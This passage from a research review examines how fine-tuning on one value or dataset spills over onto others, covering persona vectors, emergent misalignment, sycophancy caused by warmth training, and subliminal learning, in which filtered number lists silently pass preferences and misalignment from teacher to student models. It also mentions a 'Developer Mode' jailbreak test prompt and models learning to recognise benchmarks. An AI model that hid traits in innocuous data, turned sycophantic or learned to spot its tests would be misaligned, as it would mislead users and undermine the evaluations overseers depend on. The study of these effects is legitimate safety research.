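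The set is missing values about not endangering humanity because models refused to write the counterexamples. These are among the values that emergently misaligned models violate most dramatically.

The team fine-tuned four base models (Olmo-3-7B, Olmo-3-32B, Qwen-3-8B and Qwen-3-30B-A3B) in two ways:

- *SFT.* Another model wrote 5,000 conversations per value, in which the assistant puts that value above everything else.
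- *DPO.* A judge model read pairs of answers from six public preference datasets and decided which answer better followed each value. The team used 4,000 pairs per value and assigned each pair to only one value. The data stretched to 49 of the 66 values.

The team trained each of four models with two methods, for a total of eight experiments. In each experiment, they tested every trained model on all 66 values. Comparisons between experiments use the 49 values that the team trained with both methods.

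The test consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different replies. In one, a gardener who has heard a frost warning demands a yes-or-no answer about pruning roses and has no time to check local conditions. A direct answer gives the gardener what they asked for but hides uncertainty. A judge model rated which of the two values each reply favoured.

### The generalisation score

Let a₀ be the original model's adherence to value v₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a₁ be its adherence after training on value v₁. The generalisation score is the change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

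G(v₁, v₂) = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀) if adherence rises

G(v₁, v₂) = (a₁ − a₀) / a₀ if adherence falls

Suppose a model follows "acknowledge uncertainty" 60% of the time. If training on honest feedback raises this to 80%, the score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because the rate rose by half the largest possible increase. If training lowers it to 45%, the score is −0.15/0.6 = −0.25. An earlier version of the score divided by 1 − a₀ in both cases, which produced extreme results for values the model already almost always followed. A fall from 95% to 57% would have scored −7.6 instead of −0.4.

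In the DPO experiment on Qwen-3-8B, the value the model was trained on had an average score of 0.33, while the scores for other values had an average magnitude of 0.18. The average spillover onto another value was more than half as large as the intended effect, though part of this is measurement noise, which raises an average of magnitudes.

Each scenario in this design sets one value against another, so a reply that favours one counts against the other. If training made a model worse on every value equally, the scores would hardly change. The method can therefore show which values gain at the expense of others, but it is poorly suited to detecting a general turn towards malice.

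### Five ways to represent a value

Liu and colleagues compared five ways to turn a value into a vector. With each, they used the cosine similarity between the vectors for v₁ and v₂ as the forecast for G(v₁, v₂).

- *Description embeddings* use a separate text-embedding model to turn the value's one-sentence definition into a vector.
- *Behaviour embeddings* do the same with example answers that follow or violate the value.
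- *Weight differences* use the change in a model's weights after fine-tuning on the value.
- *Persona vectors* use the difference in the model's activations between answers that follow the value and answers that violate it.
- *Gradient directions* use the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at one layer, for answers that follow the value.

For the methods that need examples, the team told each base model to either uphold or violate the value, and collected up to 1,000 answers of each kind. None of these answers came from the fine-tuning data.

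### How well the forecasts worked

The measure of success is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It replaces each number with its rank and asks how well the two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose a method ranks four effects 1, 2, 3, 4 and their true ranks are 2, 1, 3, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Ranks suit this problem because a cosine of 0.4 and a generalisation score of 0.4 have no common unit.

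The best activation-based methods reached 0.45, compared with 0.05 for description embeddings. Because the measured scores contain noise, the team estimated that the ceiling for any method was 0.89 rather than 1.

The right-hand column below converts each correlation into the chance of correctly predicting which of two randomly chosen effects is larger, assuming that forecasts and effects are roughly normally distributed. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

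| Source of the forecast | Rank correlation | Two effects in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Description embeddings | 0.05 | 52% |
| Weight differences | 0.08 to 0.36 | 53% to 62% |
| Behaviour embeddings | 0.30 to 0.37 | 60% to 63% |
| Persona vectors | 0.39 to 0.50 | 63% to 67% |
| Results of another fine-tuning experiment | 0.76 on average | 78% |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.89 | 86% |

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in the ranks, while the ceiling corresponds to 79%, so the forecasts capture roughly a quarter of what a perfect method could. They are useful for deciding which side effects to test first, but a developer who relied on them instead of testing would often be wrong. A ranking also doesn't show whether a value will rise or fall. If honesty is near the bottom of the list, it might fall or it might rise less than other values.

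The method had looked weaker in *may research note* (2026), a pilot by the study's first author, Andy Liu. The pilot trained Olmo-2-7B on nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. Persona vectors reached 0.32, but this was a rough estimate because it was based on only 72 pairs.

### How much the activations add

Most of the improvement from 0.05 to 0.45 comes from replacing definitions with examples of behaviour. Behaviour embeddings reach 0.30 to 0.37 without using the trained model's activations, so the examples add about 0.3, and going from text embeddings of examples to persona vectors adds only about 0.1. A one-sentence definition may be a poor guide to what following a value looks like in practice.

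The presence claim depends on the smaller difference. If an outside text-embedding model captures much of the same structure, that structure comes largely from the texts rather than the model being trained. The extra 0.1 may reflect something specific to the model being trained, such as which values it represents as similar even when the answers read differently.

Overlap in the training data may also explain part of the result. Answers that give honest feedback on a poem often show resistance to social pressure too, so a model trained on them could learn the second value directly. The DPO procedure assigned each pair of answers to only one value, but a pair can demonstrate several. Liu and colleagues already had a judge's rating of each pair for every value, so they could test this by removing the pairs relevant to v₂ from the data for v₁ and measuring G again. If most of the effect disappeared,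 the scores would mainly reflect the data's content rather than how the model generalises.

Extracting persona vectors from the DPO pairs used for training improved the forecasts slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Computing gradient directions from the same pairs made the forecasts clearly worse. The team suggests that answers written to uphold or violate a value differ more sharply than ordinary preference pairs and so give a cleaner signal.

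### Agreement between models and between training methods

The similarities between persona vectors show which values a model represents as close together. These similarities agreed well between models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues take this as early evidence that different models share a value space.

The effects of training also agreed between experiments, with an average correlation of 0.76. That average hides a large difference:

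| Experiments compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different models, both DPO | 0.91 |
| Different models, both SFT | 0.90 |
| Same model, DPO and SFT | 0.65 |
| Different models, DPO and SFT | 0.65 |

The first figure is slightly above the estimated ceiling, so the ceiling is only approximate. Two different models trained the same way had almost the same side effects, while one model trained in two ways had noticeably different ones. When the training methods differed, side effects were no more similar within one model than across models. The two methods also used different data, so the experiments can't separate their effects. Across these four models, the side effects depend more on how the developer teaches a value, including the choice of data, than on which model learns it.

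Persona vectors give the same forecast for SFT and DPO, so they don't predict this difference. A developer could get much better forecasts by running the planned training on a small model first. The DPO results for Olmo-3-7B correlated at 0.92 with those for Qwen-3-30B-A3B, a model about four times as large from a different company. The developer would have to fine-tune the small model separately on each value, but could use the same runs to forecast results for several larger models. This method doesn't address what the representations contain.

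### Sets of values and groups of values

Developers train on many values at once, so Liu and colleagues asked whether a model retains a set of values more firmly when the values' persona vectors point in similar directions. They defined the coherence of a set as the average cosine between its members' vectors. They then chose 64 sets of six values and fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on each set with DPO.

To test robustness, the team inserted into the conversation a reply that violated the target values, as though the model had written it, and had the user answer "Tell me more". They then measured how often the model returned to its values rather than continuing in the spirit of the inserted reply, counting only the scenarios where it had originally followed those values.

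Coherence correlated with robustness at 0.43, and at 0.58 to 0.62 under two alternative measures. Coherence computed from description embeddings had no clear relationship with robustness (0.10 to 0.14). With 64 models, the 95% interval around 0.43 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. The team deliberately included unusually coherent and incoherent sets, which makes a relationship easier to detect, but the correlation would probably be lower among sets chosen at random.

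Repetition could explain the effect more simply than harmony between values. Every model was trained on 2,000 examples per value, so a model trained on six nearly identical values gets 12,000 examples of much the same behaviour, while one trained on six unrelated values gets only 2,000 of each. Comparing models trained on 2,000 and 12,000 examples of a single value would show how much of the effect comes from the number of examples.

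The team also used persona vectors to sort 266 values that an earlier study had found in real conversations with Claude. An algorithm divided the values into four groups, which the researchers named attunement (emotional support and healthy relationships), rigor (careful reasoning and good work), stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties), and integrity (professional conduct and intellectual honesty).

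The researchers then checked whether values in the same group had similar side effects in the original training runs. They used the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each item is to its own group than to the nearest other group, and expressed it in standard deviations above random groupings of the same sizes. The new grouping scored 2.61, compared with 0.95 for an existing taxonomy based on text embeddings and 1.62 for another based on theories of human values.

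The groups are less stable than the map they are drawn from. Maps of the 266 values from Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen-3-8B had a correlation of 0.82, but when the team divided each map into groups, the agreement between the groupings was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. Values seem to blend into one another, so a small change in the map can move many of them into a different group.

### Effects that run only one way

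Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it always gives the same forecast for G(v₁, v₂) and G(v₂, v₁). But training could easily produce one-way effects, as Ong and colleagues found with steering. For example, honest feedback on a novel usually involves tact, while tact does not require an opinion about the novel, so training on honesty might increase tact more than training on tact increases honesty.

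It is possible to work out how much this could cost. Suppose the scores in the two directions vary equally and have a correlation of r. The best possible symmetric forecast is their average, and its correlation with the score in either direction is

√[(1 + r)/2]

This limit is 0.87 if r is 0.5, and 0.71 even if the two directions are unrelated (r = 0). Symmetry therefore limits the forecasts, but it does not explain why they reach only 0.45 unless the effects in the two directions tend to be opposite.

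Differences between target values may matter more, as they did in Ong and colleagues' experiments. A cosine cannot represent that adherence to some values changes easily regardless of the training data.

### Whether one general factor could produce the pattern

A single factor, such as caution, could produce a correlation between cosines and side effects without a separate link between each pair of values. Suppose the loadings on this factor are 0.8 for "be careful in unfamiliar situations", 0.5 for "raise concerns before starting a task" and −0.6 for "avoid needless refusals". If both the cosine and the side effect equal the product of the two loadings, they are 0.40, −0.48 and −0.30 for the three pairs. The cosines would then predict the side effects perfectly, even though the model would have learned only how cautious to be. This is a realistic possibility because many of the 66 values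 concern either caution or unnecessary caution.

Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, found strong evidence of such a factor. They scored models on 265 values using 43,960 questions, each involving a choice between two values. A judge decided which value each answer favoured, and they converted the wins and losses into a score for each value, much like a chess rating. They measured these scores before and after fine-tuning and tried to predict the changes from the training data and the original model.

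For each training example, they computed a vector d that represents the push it gives the model, in three ways:

- the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the activations
- a difference in activations, between the dataset's answer and the model's own natural answer for SFT, or between the preferred and rejected answers for DPO
- the same difference in text embeddings instead of activations

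The forecast for a value with vector v is the average of d · v over the dataset. Sun and colleagues use these forecasts only to rank the values, because a value vector may contain a generic component that almost any dataset would shift.

The forecasts were mostly better than chance. Activation differences worked better for DPO, and text embeddings worked better for SFT. On a dataset of buggy code, the activations gave a moderate correlation and the text embeddings failed, presumably because the text of ordinary coding tasks doesn't resemble the safety-related values that fell. This result supports looking inside the model more strongly than the small advantage of persona vectors in Liu and colleagues' study does.

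The activation difference for SFT also depends on the user's request, because the model's natural answer does. This could let the method give different forecasts for the educational and insecure datasets of Betley and colleagues, though the team did not test it.

Refusals make the results harder to interpret. For many values, the model answer that best expressed the value was a refusal. In an earlier workshop paper, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, the same three researchers predicted the effects of DPO on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with a correlation of 0.741. They found that most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and concluded that the method was probably detecting this simpler tendency.

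The later study used a rewritten test in which neither the questions nor the reference answers involved refusals. The changes in values still followed the division between values that favour refusal and values that do not, though less closely, so some broader safety factor seems to connect them. Much of the variation between the value vectors also lay along two directions, one from safe to unsafe and the other from emotion to logic. Keeping only the main directions sometimes improved the forecasts slightly, which suggests that the finer distinctions between values did not carry much of the predictive signal.

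The average push of a dataset does not always predict how training will change a model. In one dataset, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. The model became less safe, because even the preferred answers were much more harmful than what it would have written by itself. The method also could not predict how large the changes would be, including how openly misaligned the models trained on bad advice would become. Sun and colleagues call their results on prediction "somewhat inconclusive".

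In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train eight models on 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. Training on any of these values made the models more validating and sycophantic, and their language more human-like. Similarity between values can't explain these changes, since they occurred whatever the value. The shared preference data might explain them, and Liu and colleagues used the same four datasets along with two others. DPO on randomly chosen pairs from those datasets would show how much of the change is unrelated to the value.

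A single factor does not explain everything. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) pushed four models towards or away from values in Schwartz's theory, mostly with example prompts, and measured how the theory's ten values moved together across scenarios. Which values moved together depended on the target. For example, promoting security involved a different set of values than suppressing hedonism. The coupling was also weak, with scores between 0.09 and 0.15 on a scale where ten values moving perfectly together would score about 3. However, this measure ignores any shift that is the same in every scenario, and a general factor might produce that kind of shift.

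Liu and colleagues could test the idea directly by removing the largest common factor from both the cosines and the generalisation scores, then correlating what remains. A correlation near zero would mean persona vectors predict only a general shift in caution or compliance. A correlation close to 0.45 would be good evidence for specific ties between values.

### Warmth and sycophancy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) provide an example of spillover between two traits in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's answers in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then used SFT to train five models on the new answers and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

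The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user mentioned a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, so the warm models were also more sycophantic. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The team also fine-tuned three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same answers. These models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the increase.

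The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, so a refusal factor like the one Sun and colleagues found can't account for this spillover. A more specific association could explain it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a model may learn from its training text that warmth and agreement go together, because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship.

Nobody predicted this result from the models' representations, but it would make a good test case. A researcher could compute vectors for warmth and sycophancy in the original models and check whether their cosine similarity is unusually high compared with other pairs of conversational traits. The cold models would provide a harder test. If training only moved a model back and forth along one direction, cold training should have reduced errors about as much as warm training increased them, but in two of the three models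 it changed them very little. This may be partly because some errors come from missing knowledge, which a colder manner can't fix. A fairer comparison would count only the questions that the original model answered correctly by default but got wrong when the user stated a false belief.

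## Predicting a dataset's side effects from activations

Sun and colleagues could forecast changes only in values for which they already had vectors. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a method that needs no such vectors. They added a dataset's own activations to an untrained model and observed how its answers changed.

### Adding a dataset's average activation

The method runs the original model on each of the n training examples and records the activation at the last token. It then averages these activations separately at each layer l:

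h̄ₗ = (1/n) Σ hᵢₗ

While the model answers test questions, the method adds this average to its activations at every layer:

aₗ ← aₗ + α h̄ₗ

The number α sets the strength. The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour of interest. For Qwen3-14B, producing the forecast took about 450 seconds on one GPU, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

Four of the datasets carry a hidden preference. The panda dataset consists of number lists that a model continued after being told to love pandas. The other three contain short, ordinary answers that models wrote after similar instructions about New York, Ronald Reagan or the UK. Human reviewers and language models removed anything that seemed connected to the favourite. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each one when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

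| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. But the method predicted almost the same rise for Reagan as for pandas, about 12 or 13 points, when the actual rise was 89 points for Reagan and 17 for pandas. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the forecast for pandas was far too low, at 23.2% against an actual 63.4%.

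For New York, the forecast had the wrong sign. Fine-tuning on neutral data reduced the rate even further, to 0.8%, so the bias in the data may have raised the rate slightly while fine-tuning in general lowered it by much more. A forecast of the difference between the two datasets' effects might have had the right sign.

The choice of α makes the successful predictions less impressive. The team tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the result from the best one, which their appendix describes as the strongest setting that brought out the behaviour while the text stayed coherent. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, the highest rate across these values can't be lower than the original rate, so this method can never predict a fall. Someone who always predicted a rise would also have been right about three of the four preferences. A fairer test would choose α using some datasets and then apply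 it to others.

Another weakness is that the method adds the whole average activation, including everything the dataset shares with ordinary text. Suppose the average is (10, 0.3) for the panda lists and (10, 0.1) for neutral lists, where the first number measures the list format and the second measures pandas. Adding the panda average moves the model 10 units towards list-writing for every 0.3 units towards pandas. Subtracting the neutral average first would leave (0, 0.2). The large shared component may explain why the model often wrote nonsense once α reached 3.

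Four Reagan examples gave about the same forecast as 256 (17.6% for both at α = 2). Wang, Xu and colleagues present this as a sign of efficiency, but it could also mean that the average captures something very general about the answers. Their controls don't rule this out. Adding random vectors reduced the Reagan rate from 9.4% to 0.2%, so these vectors may simply have disrupted the model. For neutral data, they set any forecast close to the original rate to zero, which hides how much the neutral average changed the answers.

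The team also predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers to 200 jailbreak prompts, such as one that asks it to simulate a "Developer Mode" and explain how to hack a cash machine. The original model gave unsafe answers 40.8% of the time.

| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions about safety | 47.3% | 41.9% |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | 52.1% | 44.9% |
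| Secure code | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 44.9% | 45.4% |

Training on secure code raised the unsafe rate at least as much as training on insecure code, and the forecasts for the two were nearly equal. The forecasts were correct in this respect, but they concern how well the model's refusals survive fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found their large difference between secure and insecure code on innocent questions, and the method has not yet been tested on such questions.

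For the instructions about safety, *subtracting* the average also made the model less safe. The unsafe rate was 48.0% at α = −2 and 47.3% at α = 2. Shifting the activations in either direction seems to have weakened the refusals, so the rise in the unsafe rate is poor evidence about the content of the data. The result for instructions on other topics was more sensible, since adding their average raised the rate and subtracting it made almost no difference.

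### Subliminal learning

Strangely, training a model on lists of numbers can make it like pandas. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. A "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model's output, even though that output has no meaningful connection to the trait.

In their main experiment, Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue number sequences. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers generated without the instruction had no such effect.

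Emergent misalignment can spread in the same way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it generate numbers, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A fresh GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate for models trained on numbers from the secure-code and educational models. When the insecure-code model instead wrote solutions to school math problems, and the team kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

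Putting the owl teacher's numbers in the prompt, without fine-tuning, did not change the model's preferences. Transfer between different models also mostly failed, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. Both results suggest that the signal depends on details of the particular model and that the numbers have no general meaning a reader could learn to recognise.

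Cloud and colleagues prove that a student with the same starting weights will tend to follow its teacher, whatever the text is about. The reason is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ, and let J be the matrix that records how a change in the weights alters the outputs on the training text. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. To reduce this difference, one step of gradient descent moves the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

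Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the training text. Otherwise, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, even if the text is all numbers and the teacher learned about owls. The theorem covers one small step and doesn't give the size of the effect.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small Pythia and OLMo students and found that shared starting weights help subliminal learning a great deal but are not essential. Among the Pythia students that outscored every control, the median rise in the target animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data.

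Tang and colleagues also showed that some of the signal is simple. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A program with neutral lists for comparison could detect such a shift in frequencies, but the frequencies would not show which animal the teacher preferred.

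### Steering vector distillation

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that a single vector carries most of the trait. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, and the average shift is the *teacher vector*:

v_teacher = mean of [h(cat instruction, prompt) − h(neutral instruction, prompt)]

The *student vector* is the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned student and the original model on the same prompts, both given the neutral instruction. If the account is right, the two vectors should point in similar directions, and changing them should change the preference.

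Blank and colleagues found both in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The student's shift aligned increasingly with the teacher vector during training, while the cosine similarity stayed around 0.1 for students trained on neutral numbers. Adding the student vector to the original model made it prefer the animal. Resetting the student's activations along that vector to their original values removed more than half of the learned preference. When the team removed the teacher vector while the teacher generated its numbers, a student trained on those numbers acquired almost no preference for the animal.

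A cat vector makes a model talk about cats and also changes unrelated outputs in arbitrary ways, for example by making one number slightly more likely than another. This explains how training on numbers can transmit a preference for cats. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. The student can reproduce those changes by learning the same vector, and it then acquires the preference too. A cat vector would change the numbers differently in a different model, so the preference does not transfer to that model.

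This association between a task and a preference is accidental, and no text ever expressed it. The tests in earlier sections check for associations that a researcher could guess, such as one between insecure code and malice, so a map built from those tests would not link cats to particular numbers.

The account can also be used to predict which preferences students will learn. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often Qwen named the animal when they steered it with the teacher vector. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the preference that students learned from the numbers. Steering never produced the answers "raccoon", "rabbit", "giraffe" or "frog", and students did not learn to prefer those animals either. However, Tang and colleagues found that in their models, a similar correlation disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher preferred the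 animal. Steering may therefore have indirectly measured the strength of the teacher's preference. The prediction also requires the teacher's instruction, which someone who has only the numbers would not know.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) gave the teacher its trait with a trained steering vector instead of an instruction, and the trait transferred more strongly and more consistently in four models.

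It is less clear whether an instructed teacher also passes on a vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) compared the two kinds of teacher in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of steered teachers copied the vector so closely that it appeared at the same layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of instructed teachers learned the preference at least as well in Llama, but their activations showed no comparable shift.

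Part of the disagreement could come from how the vector was defined. Hadley and Gultepe compared students with a vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the instruction. But Hadley and Gultepe also trained a single vector, which could take any direction, directly on the instructed teachers' numbers, and it did not reliably transfer the preference. The steering-vector account therefore seems right for steered teachers and for much of the effect in Blank and colleagues' models, but it probably does not apply to every instructed teacher.

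Hadley and Gultepe think accidental connections throughout the model's weights matter more. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a signal that relies on meaningful connections, but the shift in preferences became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. This supports their view but doesn't establish it, because they tried only one way of adding noise.

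Transfer also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it only with LoRA and with optimisers such as Adam, which scale the update for each weight separately. Tang and colleagues found it in a small Pythia model with neither. A forecast based only on a dataset's activations is the same for every training method, so it can't predict these differences.

### Looking for the hidden trait before training

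Subliminal data are a good test for activation methods because a human reader sees only numbers. Hadley and Gultepe ran the original models on 512 lists from a steered teacher and 512 from a neutral one, then subtracted one average activation from the other. The difference was unrelated to the animal's vector, and steering with it had no coherent effect on preferences. They found nothing with lists from instructed teachers either.

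This is hard to reconcile with the panda forecast, which also used number lists from an instructed teacher. Qwen3-14B's activations may contain a signal that those of Gemma and Llama lack, but Hadley and Gultepe used the cleaner measure, because they subtracted neutral lists. A simple check would be to add the average activation for owl lists to Qwen3-14B and ask for its favourite animal. If "panda" became as common as it did with the panda lists, the forecast's success would not have come from a hidden preference for pandas.

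Gradients worked better than activations. In Gemma, the average gradient of the loss on each steered teacher's lists aligned with the right animal's vector, and steering with it moderately increased the preference for that animal. The advantage over activations makes sense because activations represent the text the model is processing, while the gradient depends on how that text differs from what the model would have predicted. The alignment was weaker in Llama, where steering with the gradient had no clear effect. For instructed teachers, the gradients revealed nothing in either model. Hadley and Gultepe add that they probably wouldn't have identified the animals without already having the correct vectors.

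Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, explain why the gradient can be such a poor guide. They gave a teacher a known vector Δ_T and let the student learn only a vector of its own, so they could measure exactly how much of the trait it recovered. At the start of training, the student's first step points approximately along

F Δ_T

where F is a Fisher matrix, which here measures how much each component of the vector changes the model's predictions about the numbers. The first step therefore exaggerates the components that matter for writing numbers and nearly ignores the rest.

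Suppose the trait vector is (1, 3), and F multiplies the first component by 1 and the second by 0.01. The first step points along (1, 0.03), which has a cosine of only 0.34 with the trait vector. Further training corrects this. After k steps with a learning rate of η, a component that F multiplies by λ has recovered this share of its full value:

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

With η = 1, the student's vector after 100 steps is about (1, 1.9), and the cosine has risen to 0.99. So training on a dataset can instill a trait almost completely even when the initial gradient is barely aligned with that trait.

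In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each token recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences. When trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled, the student recovered it much less accurately, even with tens of thousands of sequences. Sampling adds noise, and the process that slowly recovers the weak components also amplifies the noise in them.

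Someone auditing a dataset usually has only the finished text, and so faces this noise. Chen and colleagues improved the first gradient by partly reversing the effect of F, but they chose the strength of the correction by checking the result against the true vector, which an auditor looking for an unknown trait would not have.

### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Preference data are easier to analyse because every prompt comes with two answers to compare. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used this to predict what DPO would teach a model. They studied Dolci, an open dataset that the developers of OLMo use for post-training. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT examples and trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations. Their main analysis then had four steps:

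1. Group features that tend to be active together into clusters. Each cluster stands for a concept, such as refusal or religious discussion.
2. Group the pairs of answers by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer the dataset prefers.
3. Score each pair i on each concept m. A feature counts +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The score uᵢₘ is the average over the features in the cluster.
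4. For each group of pairs k, subtract the average score outside the group from the average score inside it:

Δₖₘ = mean of uᵢₘ inside group k − mean of uᵢₘ outside it

The subtraction matters because preferred answers may be longer and so activate more features of every kind. Suppose refusal features score −0.30 among answers to dangerous requests and 0.05 elsewhere. The difference of −0.35 predicts that DPO will make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The team kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

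A second version of the analysis groups the prompts and identifies which concepts the dataset favours for each kind of prompt. It can find narrower patterns, such as flattery that appears only in answers about physics.

The team then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. Predictions from the main analysis explained 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed, compared with 58% for the prompt-based version. The second figure is lower partly because a typical group of prompts made up about 0.1% of the data.

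These forecasts are by far the best in this section, but they were also easier to make. The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, and DPO trains the model to favour the preferred answers. The high figures are therefore mainly evidence that the model learned what the dataset rewards. Spillover would be a change in something the dataset does not directly reward.

The method is still useful because some of these rewards were unintended. Many preferred answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, and the model performed worse on separate safety benchmarks after DPO. The prompt-based analysis also correctly predicted four narrower changes. The model became more flattering about users' physics theories, wrote more questionable fan fiction, got better at recognising which benchmark a question came from, and added more links, almost all of them invented, to answers on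 sensitive topics.

Bhalla and colleagues next tried to prevent these changes. Their most successful method was reward shaping, which subtracts a concept's score s from the reward r:

r′ = r − λs

The model then gains less from expressing the concept, and the number λ controls how much less. Reversing the sign encourages the concept instead. The team used the reversed sign to promote refusals of harmful requests in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It restored refusals fairly consistently without making the models refuse harmless requests more often. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

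The narrower behaviours were harder to prevent. The best intervention for each reduced it on average, but only the fall in invented links was statistically significant. Questionable fan fiction increased even after the team removed matching examples from the DPO data. The team suggests that other examples strengthened it because the behaviours are correlated, and they found many more examples of it in the earlier SFT data. We would expect this increase if the model associates ordinary fan fiction with the questionable kind, but the filter only searched for certain text patterns and may have missed some examples.

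Formatting provides clearer evidence of such ties because a program can count it. When the team tried to suppress a single habit, such as bold text, the model often also used fewer tables, emojis and dashes. The tools caused some of this, because a probe trained to detect bold text partly detected heavy formatting in general, so the intervention penalised all of it. Interventions based on sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects but also reduced the targeted habit less.

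### Predicting which questions go wrong

Zhang and colleagues predicted differences between test questions instead of changes in concepts. They recorded the original model's activations for each question and measured how far these lay along 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Predictions from activations explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fitting. Their typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 points for a forecast that gave every question the average score. Activations from the pretrained model worked about as well as those from the chat model.

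Although the activations come from before fine-tuning, the regression needs scores from the fine-tuned model. A developer would have to train on the dataset and test the model on some questions before predicting the scores for the rest. This could reduce testing, but it can't screen a dataset before training. The regression might also succeed by detecting topics that tend to produce harmful answers. Comparing it with a regression on text embeddings of the same questions would show whether the model's activations add anything.

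A second analysis did use the training data, or at least its prompts. Zhang and colleagues found the 128 main directions along which the training prompts' activations varied. For each test prompt, they calculated how much of its activation a lay within those directions:

overlap = ‖part of a within the training directions‖ / ‖a‖

For instance, if the activation minus the training prompts' average is (3, 4) and the training prompts vary only along the first dimension, the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. The team then fine-tuned the model and checked how well the shifts in the training prompts' activations could reconstruct the shift in each test prompt's activation.

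Test prompts with more overlap shifted more like the training prompts, as the calculation for a linear layer suggests. At the last token in the middle layer, overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. Overlap explained only 26% of the variation at the final layer, and 25% at the middle layer when the team averaged over all the tokens in the prompt.

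A similar shift isn't necessarily harmful, because its direction depends on the training answers, which this measure ignores. Zhang and colleagues paired chemistry questions that people had posted online with either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answer. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, but the low-rated answers caused more. Since the questions were identical, their overlap with any test prompt was identical too. The same is true of the original secure-code and insecure-code datasets. Overlap between prompts can help predict where a dataset's effects will appear, but a developer can't use it to determine which of these datasets is safer to use.

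## Predicting side effects by reading the data

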